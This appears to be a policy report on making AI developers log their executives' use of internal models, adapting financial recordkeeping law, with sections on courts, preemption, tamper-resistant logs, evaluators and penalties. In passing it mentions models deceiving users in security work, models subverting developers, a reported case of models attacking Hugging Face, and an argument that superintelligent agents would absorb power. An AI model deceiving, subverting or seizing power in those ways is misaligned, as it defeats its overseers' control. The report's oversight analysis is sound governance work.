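In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC cannot impose civil penalties for securities fraud in its in-house proceedings, because the Seventh Amendment entitles the accused to a jury. The Court relied mainly on the penalty's punitive purpose, but also noted that securities fraud closely resembles common-law fraud. A failure to keep prompts has no obvious common-law equivalent, so an agency could argue that an older exception still lets it impose this kind of fine itself. But the Court warned against applying that exception broadly, so a new statute would be safer if it did not depend on the exception.

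On 4 June 2026, the Court approved a legally safer design when it upheld the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) procedure by eight votes to one. The FCC had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains why the procedure survived. A company can refuse to pay an FCC order. To collect, the Justice Department must then sue within five years and prove the case to a jury, which gives no weight to the FCC's findings. Until the government wins, no interest accrues and the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against the company.

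Congress could copy this for missing prompts. The agency would investigate, publish its findings and propose a fine, and the developer could pay or wait for a trial. Many companies would probably pay to avoid having their executives' prompts read in open court. However, the Justice Department might decline to sue, for instance because the administration was friendly with the company. As the Congressional Research Service notes, Congress can instead let an agency bring its own cases.

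An agency that licensed people as well as companies could also seek to ban individuals from the industry. In January 2026 a federal court in Washington dismissed a lawsuit by two investment advisers who had each paid $25,000 to settle with the SEC and then faced an in-house proceeding to ban them from the industry. The court read *Jarkesy* as limited to monetary penalties, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Another judge of the same court had already ruled the same way, though neither ruling binds other courts. An executive might fear a ban more than a fine that shareholders pay, but an agency can only ban people from an industry whose members it oversees.

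### What executives and companies would object to

Developers would probably argue first that a log of prompts records thought. Unlike a banker texting someone else, an executive who works through an idea with a model is close to thinking aloud, and may think less freely if an inspector could later read the log.

*Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) would help AI developers challenge such a requirement. California had required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, saying it needed them to detect fraud. The Court found that the state collected the names from every charity but rarely used them to start an investigation, and struck the rule down as poorly matched to its purpose. A law that sent every executive's prompts to a government database would have the same flaw. It would be easier to defend a law that left the logs with the company until a specific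 inquiry called for them. Because the case was about freedom of association, a court might also be more lenient about business records.

Narrower rules do not fully answer the objection. The prompts an investigator would most want often show an executive considering something improper before deciding whether to do it, and some executives will decide against it. A law could limit the harm by covering only the company's most capable or least restricted models. Executives could then still think privately with a notebook, or with an ordinary chatbot that has the same limits as everyone else's.

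That separation would also protect staff privacy, since people ask chatbots about illnesses and divorces. Qatalyst's company phones archived business messages but not private ones, and a developer could likewise require executives to keep personal matters off its internal models. Colleagues would still appear in the log, for example when an executive asked for help with a performance review, but fewer would appear if the log covered a few dozen senior people instead of the whole staff.

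Attorney-client privilege would let a company withhold some of the log from investigators. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can protect what employees tell a company's lawyers in confidence, but not the underlying facts. Companies usually list the documents they withhold, with dates and general subjects, and a judge can settle disputes. An executive might label every awkward prompt as preparation for a lawyer. The company's own lawyers usually answer to the chief executive, so an outside lawyer would be better placed to sort the log.

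Trade secrets are a bigger problem for AI developers than for most banks, because their leaders' prompts may describe training methods that competitors or foreign governments want to steal. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Court held that the government may owe compensation if it discloses trade secrets after promising confidentiality. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department set up secure ways to submit sensitive reports and protect the trade secrets in them. Having inspectors read the log at the developer's offices would probably protect better against theft, because it avoids creating a second copy.

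### Which legal route could reach the prompts?

Even a well-drafted record-keeping duty needs a law or contract to make it binding. The table compares the options as of early December 2026.

| Route | Developers it would bind | Could it require a log of executives' prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | All above a chosen size | Yes, if Congress passed one |
| State law | Those operating in the state | Yes, unless federal law overrides it |
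| Government contract | Those selling to the government | Yes, most safely for work under the contract |
| Securities law | Those with publicly traded shares | Not under the current accounting provisions |
| EU law | Those selling in the EU | Not under the AI Act as it stands |

A federal statute would be the strongest route. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will lack the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds majority needed in each house to override a veto. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", so a duty aimed at chief executives would need Republican support.

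The FRONTIER Act could still move closer to such a duty. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to add disclosures and audits on the use of AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. An auditor would want to know who had instructed the systems to do what, and a usage log would be the obvious evidence. The sponsors also seem willing to consider large penalties. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), each violation of the bill's emergency provisions could cost up to $10 million a day. Thirty days of one violation could cost $300 million, more than twice what any bank paid the SEC over texting.

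### State law and federal preemption

Several of the largest developers are headquartered in California, so the state could regulate much of their leaders' conduct without reaching beyond its borders. Valid federal law would preempt, or override, any conflicting state law, but Congress has not preempted state AI laws in general. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

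An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some broadband funding to states whose laws the administration considers onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI rules. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor the commission can override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC has the better argument about the order, because a president cannot cancel a state law without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

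However, political pressure can stop a state AI bill without a court ruling. A Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports passed a House committee unanimously, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). States can also resist, as Connecticut's governor did by signing a broad AI law despite industry opposition.

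The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A state law on executives' prompts might survive if it were written to expose fraud or abuse of power, because the bill is about catastrophic risk. The bill also exempts state rules for users of AI, and a chief executive who asks a model for help is a user. A developer would argue that the state law regulates it as a developer, and a court could agree. Trahan's revision of 19 November would make this question less important, because states could keep laws more protective than the federal one.

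### Contracts, share listings and Europe

A government agency that buys AI services could make prompt logs a condition of the contract. A developer that falsely certified its logs to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, a far more serious threat than California's $1 million penalties. The condition would be easiest to defend if it covered only staff working on the contract, because in a 2013 case about HIV/AIDS funding the Supreme Court refused to let the government use grants to control what recipients said outside the funded program. A developer could turn down the contract, and a later administration could drop the condition.

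Securities law now applies directly to more AI developers. Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and SpaceX, which also develops AI models, went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A company that registers its shares must publish audited accounts and keep books that accurately reflect its transactions and use of its assets. But unlike a registered broker-dealer, it does not have to archive its business communications for the SEC's inspectors.

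If a finance chief asked a model how to disguise a loss and then booked a false sale, the false entry would break the accounting rules, but failing to save the prompt would not. A prompt might count as a required record if it were part of the company's evidence that its financial controls work, but that would cover very little of what a chief executive does. Alphabet and Meta have been public companies for years without any general duty to save their leaders' prompts.

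The AI Act has no rule on executives' prompts for the EU's AI Office to enforce. European legislators could add one for companies that sell models in the EU, backed by fines based on worldwide turnover. The rule would have to comply with EU privacy law, which limits personal data to what is necessary and so favors covering only a few people. The EU would have to rely mainly on fines against a company run from San Francisco, since its inspectors cannot simply go to the head office and inspect the log.

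## Which parts of the financial model would carry over to AI executives?

A law could fairly easily extend the financial recordkeeping duty to AI developers, but two things that made it enforceable against banks would be harder to copy. Regulators had a legal right to read the banks' records, and most unrecorded texts left a copy on someone else's phone. No regulator has a clear right to read an AI developer's usage logs, and a prompt has no human recipient who might keep it. Because the developer runs both the model and the log, recording is cheaper, but insiders can alter the record.

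### Who wants to record leaders' AI use

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worried that leaders with capable models would no longer need staff who might refuse, leak or testify. A log of the leaders' model use would replace some of the evidence those staff could have given.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies should govern internal use of AI, describes a similar danger: a company could secretly use highly advanced systems to concentrate economic power or, in the extreme case, to carry out a coup. Among other measures, it proposes that each company adopt an internal usage policy stating who may use its most capable systems and under what conditions. Companies would carry out these proposals themselves and would have no obligations until certain trigger conditions were met.

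The banking rules require a broker-dealer to archive messages from its first day of business, because nobody knows in advance which ones an investigator will need. Recording AI executives might still work if it began when a model reached a certain level of capability, but if it began only when a leader came under suspicion, it would miss the leader's earlier prompts.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) comes closer to recommending a usage log. It lists what developers should disclose about their internal models, including whether they log all interactions, search the logs for unusual patterns, and require more than one person's approval for sensitive operations. It also covers security tests that simulate a disloyal insider, including one who works with a foreign intelligence service. But disclosure alone would not create a log, because a company could comply by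 truthfully reporting that it kept no record of its executives' use.

Many people who want more monitoring of internal use worry more about the models than about the executives. According to *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, outsiders should assume that a developer cannot see all the ways its staff use its models unless the developer says otherwise. The paper's concern is that a model might deceive its users while writing security code or analyzing safety tests. A log kept to catch such deception would also contain the executive's half of the conversation, so a developer may end up with records of its leaders' use without deciding that it distrusts them.

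Some doubters think that leaders are the wrong people to watch. *Control Inversion*, a paper highlighted by the AI research newsletter Import AI (2025), argues that superintelligent agents would absorb power instead of granting it to the people who built them. If that is right, recording a chief executive's prompts would protect against someone who would soon lose control anyway. The argument has less force for the period before superintelligence, when models can draft, search and analyze for an executive but still mostly follow instructions. Even if the paper is right, people trying to regain control would want to know who had given an AI system access to what.

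A skeptic could also point out that no case of a top AI executive misusing the company's own model seems to be publicly documented. This is only mildly reassuring, because such misuse would rarely come to light without a log or a witness.

The nearest recent case involves an ordinary employee. Dellinger (2026), in *Man Accused of Bugging OpenAI Said Elon Musk Was His Role Model*, reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI employee on 9 October 2026 and accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in the company's offices. According to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*, the evidence includes queries to a chatbot made on his spouse's account. The allegations are unproven, but investigators evidently found the chatbot records useful. The use of a spouse's account also shows why a usage log should identify the person typing as well as the account.

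### The eight elements

The financial model has eight main parts. The table compares each with a possible version for AI leaders.

| Element | Financial version | AI version | Does the analogy hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered firm | Firms registered with the SEC or CFTC | Developers above a size threshold | Partly, as no register exists |
| Covered persons | Anyone who does the firm's business, at any rank | Leaders who can use internal models, or all staff | Yes |
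| Record | Business messages sent or received | Prompts, answers and actions the model took | Only with a new definition |
| Retention | Usually three to five years, with protection against tampering | The same | Yes, but insiders run the whole system |
| Production on request | Promptly, and complete | The same, from one central log | Yes, and with less searching |
| Supervision | Managers review their staff | The board or an outsider reviews the chief executive | Weakly |
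| Inspection | Examiners with a legal right to the records | Evaluators whom the company invites | No |
| Penalty | Mostly fines on firms | Fines on firms, perhaps bans for individuals | Yes, if the fine grows with the company |

### Which companies and which people

A bank knows that it has to keep records because it registered. A law on AI developers would instead need a test for which companies it covers, and Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) offers one for catastrophic risk. That test would cover a company that trains models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Lawmakers could use the same test to decide which companies must keep their leaders' records.

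The test might miss a company with 40 employees and a very capable model, which could fall below both dollar thresholds even though its chief executive would have fewer colleagues to get past than the head of a large developer. Anthropic notes that the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a capability threshold may then make more sense. For leaders' records, capability seems the better test from the start, though it is harder to measure than revenue.

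Deciding whom to record is simpler, because the financial rules make no exception for rank and an AI rule could copy that. If it covered only leaders, it would need to include directors and any controlling shareholder with access to the models, since a person can direct a company without holding a job there. It would also need to cover assistants who type on a leader's behalf, though delegation is less worrying than an executive using the model alone, because an assistant is a potential witness.

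AI agents make it harder to trace actions to a person. If a chief executive gives an agent a goal on Monday and the agent takes 300 steps by Wednesday, the log has to link every step to the chief executive. Otherwise an investigator would find only a long list of actions by an automated account.

### How much to record

An AI rule would have to explicitly cover prompts and answers, or companies would argue over whether a prompt counts as a message, as financial firms already do. It should also cover which version of the model the leader used, which restrictions were off, and which files and tools the model used. An instruction such as "find out who is behind this" reads quite differently alongside a list of the mailboxes the model then searched.

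The harder choice is between a broad rule, like the "business as such" standard for broker-dealers, and a narrow one, like the list of subjects for investment advisers. A narrow AI rule might cover only prompts about developing models or about catastrophic risk. It would intrude less on executives and would probably be easier to defend in court. But it would miss most of the conduct that Davidson and colleagues had in mind, such as deceiving a regulator or spying on a rival. Executives would also have to decide, as they typed, whether each prompt fell within the rule. Senvest's rule on emergency texts relied on the same kind of judgment and failed.

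A broad rule would record every exchange between a leader and an internal model, so a stolen log would do more damage. Developers' security gives some reason for concern. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times investigation, reports that independent researchers found bugs that let them view OpenAI staff's internal communications, and flaws that would have let them read ChatGPT users' chat logs. OpenAI said it had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers reported.

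The best compromise is probably for the company to log everything and for an outside lawyer to release only the entries on subjects listed in the law, such as dealings with regulators, surveillance of people, safety tests and control of the company. Banks already do something similar when they archive whole channels. This approach depends on trusting the lawyer, and it doesn't help an executive who would think less freely knowing that a log exists. But a full log allows mistakes in sorting to be corrected later, which would be impossible if the prompts had never been recorded.

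### Cheap to keep and easy to change

A developer runs the systems that handle every request to its internal models, whereas JPMorgan had no control over WhatsApp. If 50 leaders each had 200 exchanges a day with an internal model, and each exchange took up ten kilobytes, or roughly 1,500 words, the records would total 100 megabytes a day. A year of them would take up about 37 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. Agents that open files and run tools might produce a hundred times as much, which would still fit on one large disk.

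The cost argument that brokers make against storing communications is therefore weak here. The real expense would be in protecting and reviewing the log.

Some developers already see the value of keeping such data on other people's use of their models. Anthropic lets many customers choose "zero data retention", under which it does not keep their exchanges. But according to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its earlier safety commitments, offering this to every customer would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse. The same reasoning applies to the company's own leaders, who may have access to stronger models with fewer restrictions.

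Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a target of 1 January 2027 for moving toward an "eyes on everything" state. The company would keep central records of all its critical AI development activities and use AI to search them for concerning behavior by insiders, both human and AI. This is probably the closest voluntary plan to a bank's archive. However, a chief executive's private use of a model to fight a rival may not count as a development activity. Anthropic can also change its goals. In May 2026 it decided against setting a new public goal on data retention, though it said it was working on a major project to improve its practices.

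The people who run the whole system can record everything, but they can also delete the records. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) reviews the security controls that AI companies describe publicly and notes that Anthropic claims protection against unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated ones. Those controls mainly protect the models, so they are only indirect evidence of how well logs are protected. A chief executive also doesn't need technical skill to alter a log, because the engineers who have that skill work for the chief executive.

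Three measures would make alteration harder:

- **Two-person approval.** Nobody could delete or edit an entry alone, and one of the two approvers would work outside the chief executive's chain of command.
- **Signed outputs.** Anthropic says it now signs all its internal token traffic, the stream of text fragments that its models process, so that it can check which model produced an output. It designed this to catch attackers who tamper with a model. If the person altering the log did not control the signing key, a rewritten answer would also fail the check.
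- **A fingerprint held outside.** Each night the developer would run the day's log through a formula that produces a short code, and send the code to a regulator. Changing one letter of the log would produce a different code. The regulator could later check that the log was intact without ever having stored a copy of it.

None of these measures would recover a deleted entry or reveal an exchange the system never recorded. A regulator could look for missing entries by comparing the log with records of how much computing the model had used, but a few short conversations would use too little to notice.

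Storing a full encrypted copy of the log with an outside custodian would do more than storing a fingerprint, because the copy would serve the same purpose as a recipient's copy of a text message. But it would give thieves another target, so the fingerprint may be a better first step.

Leaders could also use a model outside the recorded system, such as another company's chatbot. In finance, the solution was to ban business on unrecorded channels. A developer would need the same ban and would have the same difficulty enforcing it. But executives may be less tempted to break it than bankers were. WhatsApp worked as well for bankers as the recorded channel, or better, while an outside model would usually be weaker than the developer's best unreleased one or would refuse more requests. An executive who avoided the log would therefore often give up the capability that made misuse worrying. The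 temptation would grow whenever outside models caught up.

An AI developer could produce the records more easily than banks did, because it could search one central log in minutes instead of collecting personal phones. A law could require an outside party to run the search and the developer to certify which systems the log covers.

### Who would check the chief executive?

At a bank, each manager is supposed to supervise the people below them. But only the board ranks above a company's chief executive, and it meets a few times a year and gets most of its information from management.

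A New York Times investigation carried by DT Next suggests that staff can do little when executives want to move fast. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols, and its models later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The dispute was about monitoring models and doesn't show that anyone misused them, but staff would probably have even less success asking to monitor the executives themselves.

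*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers adopting internal audit, which banks already use. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company follows its own rules, and they usually report to the board. They could review the logs of executives' AI use each quarter and report their findings to the directors. But if the chief executive holds most of the votes, or has chosen most of the directors, the findings would go to people who depend on the person under review. A law could require the company to send serious findings to a regulator as well.

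The financial duty to supervise would still be worth copying. Under it, a company could face a charge for never checking its chief executive's log, even if the log was complete.

Inspection is the biggest gap between finance and AI. SEC and FINRA examiners can visit a broker-dealer and ask for its messages. The closest thing at an AI company is an embedded evaluator, an outside researcher who works inside the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same access as employees, because testing a finished model could not have caught incidents that arose earlier in development. That reasoning also applies to leaders, who may use a model long before its release.

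Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team has six people, and Anthropic compared the scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. But Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

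This is a real gain in independence, but the comparison with bank examiners is too generous, because a bank cannot choose its examiner, set the terms of the examination or end it. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which carries a Reuters report, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking, as recently as 5 October 2026, strict control over what evaluators could publish. One proposal was to have the labs' employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

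Financial ties are another difference. Anthropic will pay Accenture, another of its evaluators, for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued against embedding firms that do other significant business with the lab.

OpenAI's version is more limited. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes agreements that the company signed on 16 November with four outside groups, each with its own assignment. He thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will send six people for four months. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes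 it independently. If an engineer told an Apollo examiner that an executive had ordered the deletion of a log, Apollo could not publish the claim without meeting one of those conditions.

These assessments are mainly about how models behave. One of Apollo's tasks is to check whether models have tried to subvert their developers during internal use, which may require reading some of what staff asked them to do. An evaluator could come across an executive's misuse that way, much as the CFTC came across WhatsApp use while investigating trades, but nobody has assigned evaluators to look for such misuse.

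They also couldn't read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Reading only the leaders' logs would be a much smaller job than reading the whole company's, but the 50 leaders in the storage example would still produce 10,000 exchanges a day, which would take 167 hours to read at a minute each. A random 1% sample would take an hour and forty minutes. It would have only a 5% chance of including any part of a scheme that took five prompts, but a 63% chance if the scheme took 100. Random sampling would therefore catch habits much better than single episodes, which software would have to flag.

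Routine examiners did not find the first unrecorded texts at JPMorgan, Bank of America or Nomura. At AI companies, such examiners would help mainly by making leaders expect that someone might look.

### A chief executive plans a boardroom fight

Suppose the chief executive of a large private developer learns on a Friday that three of the seven directors want a new leader. Over the weekend, the executive makes five requests to an unreleased model that refuses fewer requests than the public version. The table shows which of the five would be recorded under a broad rule that covers all use of internal models, and which under a narrow rule that covers only safety and model development.

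| Request to the model | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Could an investigator read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how directors can call a special meeting | Yes | No | Yes, if control of the company is a listed subject |
| Prepare questions for the company's lawyer | Yes | No | Perhaps not, because of attorney-client privilege |
| Search the three directors' work email and list their allies | Yes | No | Yes |
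| Draft a board memo that omits a failed safety test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suggest how to explain the dispute to a teenage child | Yes | No | No, an outside lawyer should withhold it |

The narrow rule would not cover the search of the directors' email, which may be the worst of the five requests. It would cover the memo only because the executive chose to hide a safety test rather than, say, a bad sales forecast.

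The company is large and the user is its chief executive, so the covered-firm and covered-person tests are met. Under the broad rule, the log would also list the mailboxes the model opened. If the executive asked an engineer on Monday to erase the weekend's entries, the second approver could refuse. If the engineer and the approver both agreed to erase them, the log would no longer match the fingerprint the regulator received on Sunday night.

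Producing records on request would achieve nothing at first, because the directors do not know about the search and so nobody would ask. Discovering the search would depend on supervision. Software might flag it within minutes, but a general counsel who reports to the chief executive might withhold the alert. The board's audit committee might include the directors whose email the model had read, and they could use the rest of the log to their advantage in the dispute, even though planning for a boardroom fight and asking for advice about the bylaws are legitimate. The alert should therefore go to someone outside the dispute, who would pass on only the email search and the memo.

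Today's embedded evaluators would probably not help. Their main job is to assess risks from AI systems, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR cannot see legally privileged information at Anthropic. An executive who labeled the whole weekend's work as preparation for a lawyer could hide much of it, at least until a judge examined the label.

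If the log survived intact, the chief executive would have broken no recordkeeping rule. The log of the email search would be evidence for some other claim, such as a breach of the executive's duties to the company, and the directors would have to bring that claim. A recording duty needs a separate rule limiting what leaders may do with the models, because otherwise an executive could openly misuse a model and still comply with the recording duty.

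### What size of penalty would deter?

The largest penalty any bank paid the SEC over texting was $125 million. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That figure is unaudited and extrapolated from a short period to a full year. At that rate, $125 million is about 17 hours of revenue.

| Penalty | Share of a $65bn annual rate | Equivalent time |
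|---|---|---|
| $1 million, California's maximum per violation | 0.0015% | 8 minutes |
| $125 million, the largest SEC texting fine | 0.19% | 17 hours |
| $1.95 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover | 3% | 11 days |

The 3% figure matches the EU AI Act's maximum fine for many breaches. The EU calculates that maximum from the previous year's turnover, so it would be well below $1.95 billion for a company growing this fast.

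A fine of seventeen hours' revenue matters to a finance department, and fines of that size did lead banks to buy recording software. But a board deciding whether to log its executives has very different incentives from a chief executive deciding whether to avoid the log. Suppose the chief executive owns 2% of the company and a fine lowers the total value of its shares by the amount of the fine. The table gives the executive's expected cost, which is the loss multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

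| Fine on the company | Executive's share of the loss | Expected cost, 10% chance of discovery | Expected cost, 90% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 million | $2.5 million | $250,000 | $2.25 million |
| $1.95 billion | $39 million | $3.9 million | $35.1 million |

An executive trying to keep control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars might easily accept an expected cost of $250,000, or even a few million. Only the entry that combines the larger fine with likely discovery looks frightening, and even then other shareholders would together bear 49 times as much of the cost as the executive responsible.

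Better detection can provide much of the deterrence. Raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 90% multiplies the expected penalty by nine, whatever the size of the fine. Tamper-proof logs and outside fingerprints might achieve that without Congress having to approve billion-dollar penalties for missing records. Logs and fingerprints would help less against an executive who never used the recorded system.

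Penalizing executives personally would be more direct than fining their companies. Morgan Stanley took more than $1 million from some bankers, but a board is unlikely to do the same to a chief executive who dominates it. A ban from running any frontier developer would probably deter more, but lawmakers would have to create that power, since no agency licenses AI executives.

The penalty for a missing log also has to be compared with the penalty for what the log would have revealed. Gorman, the former Nomura trader, owed only $90,000 for his false statements. If an executive's prompts would prove a serious fraud, the executive would be better off losing them and paying a modest fine. Federal law already makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct an investigation, which covers an executive who deletes a log for that purpose. It is much less clear that the law covers an executive who arranged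 in advance for no log to exist, so a recording duty should penalize switching off the log at least as severely as erasing it.
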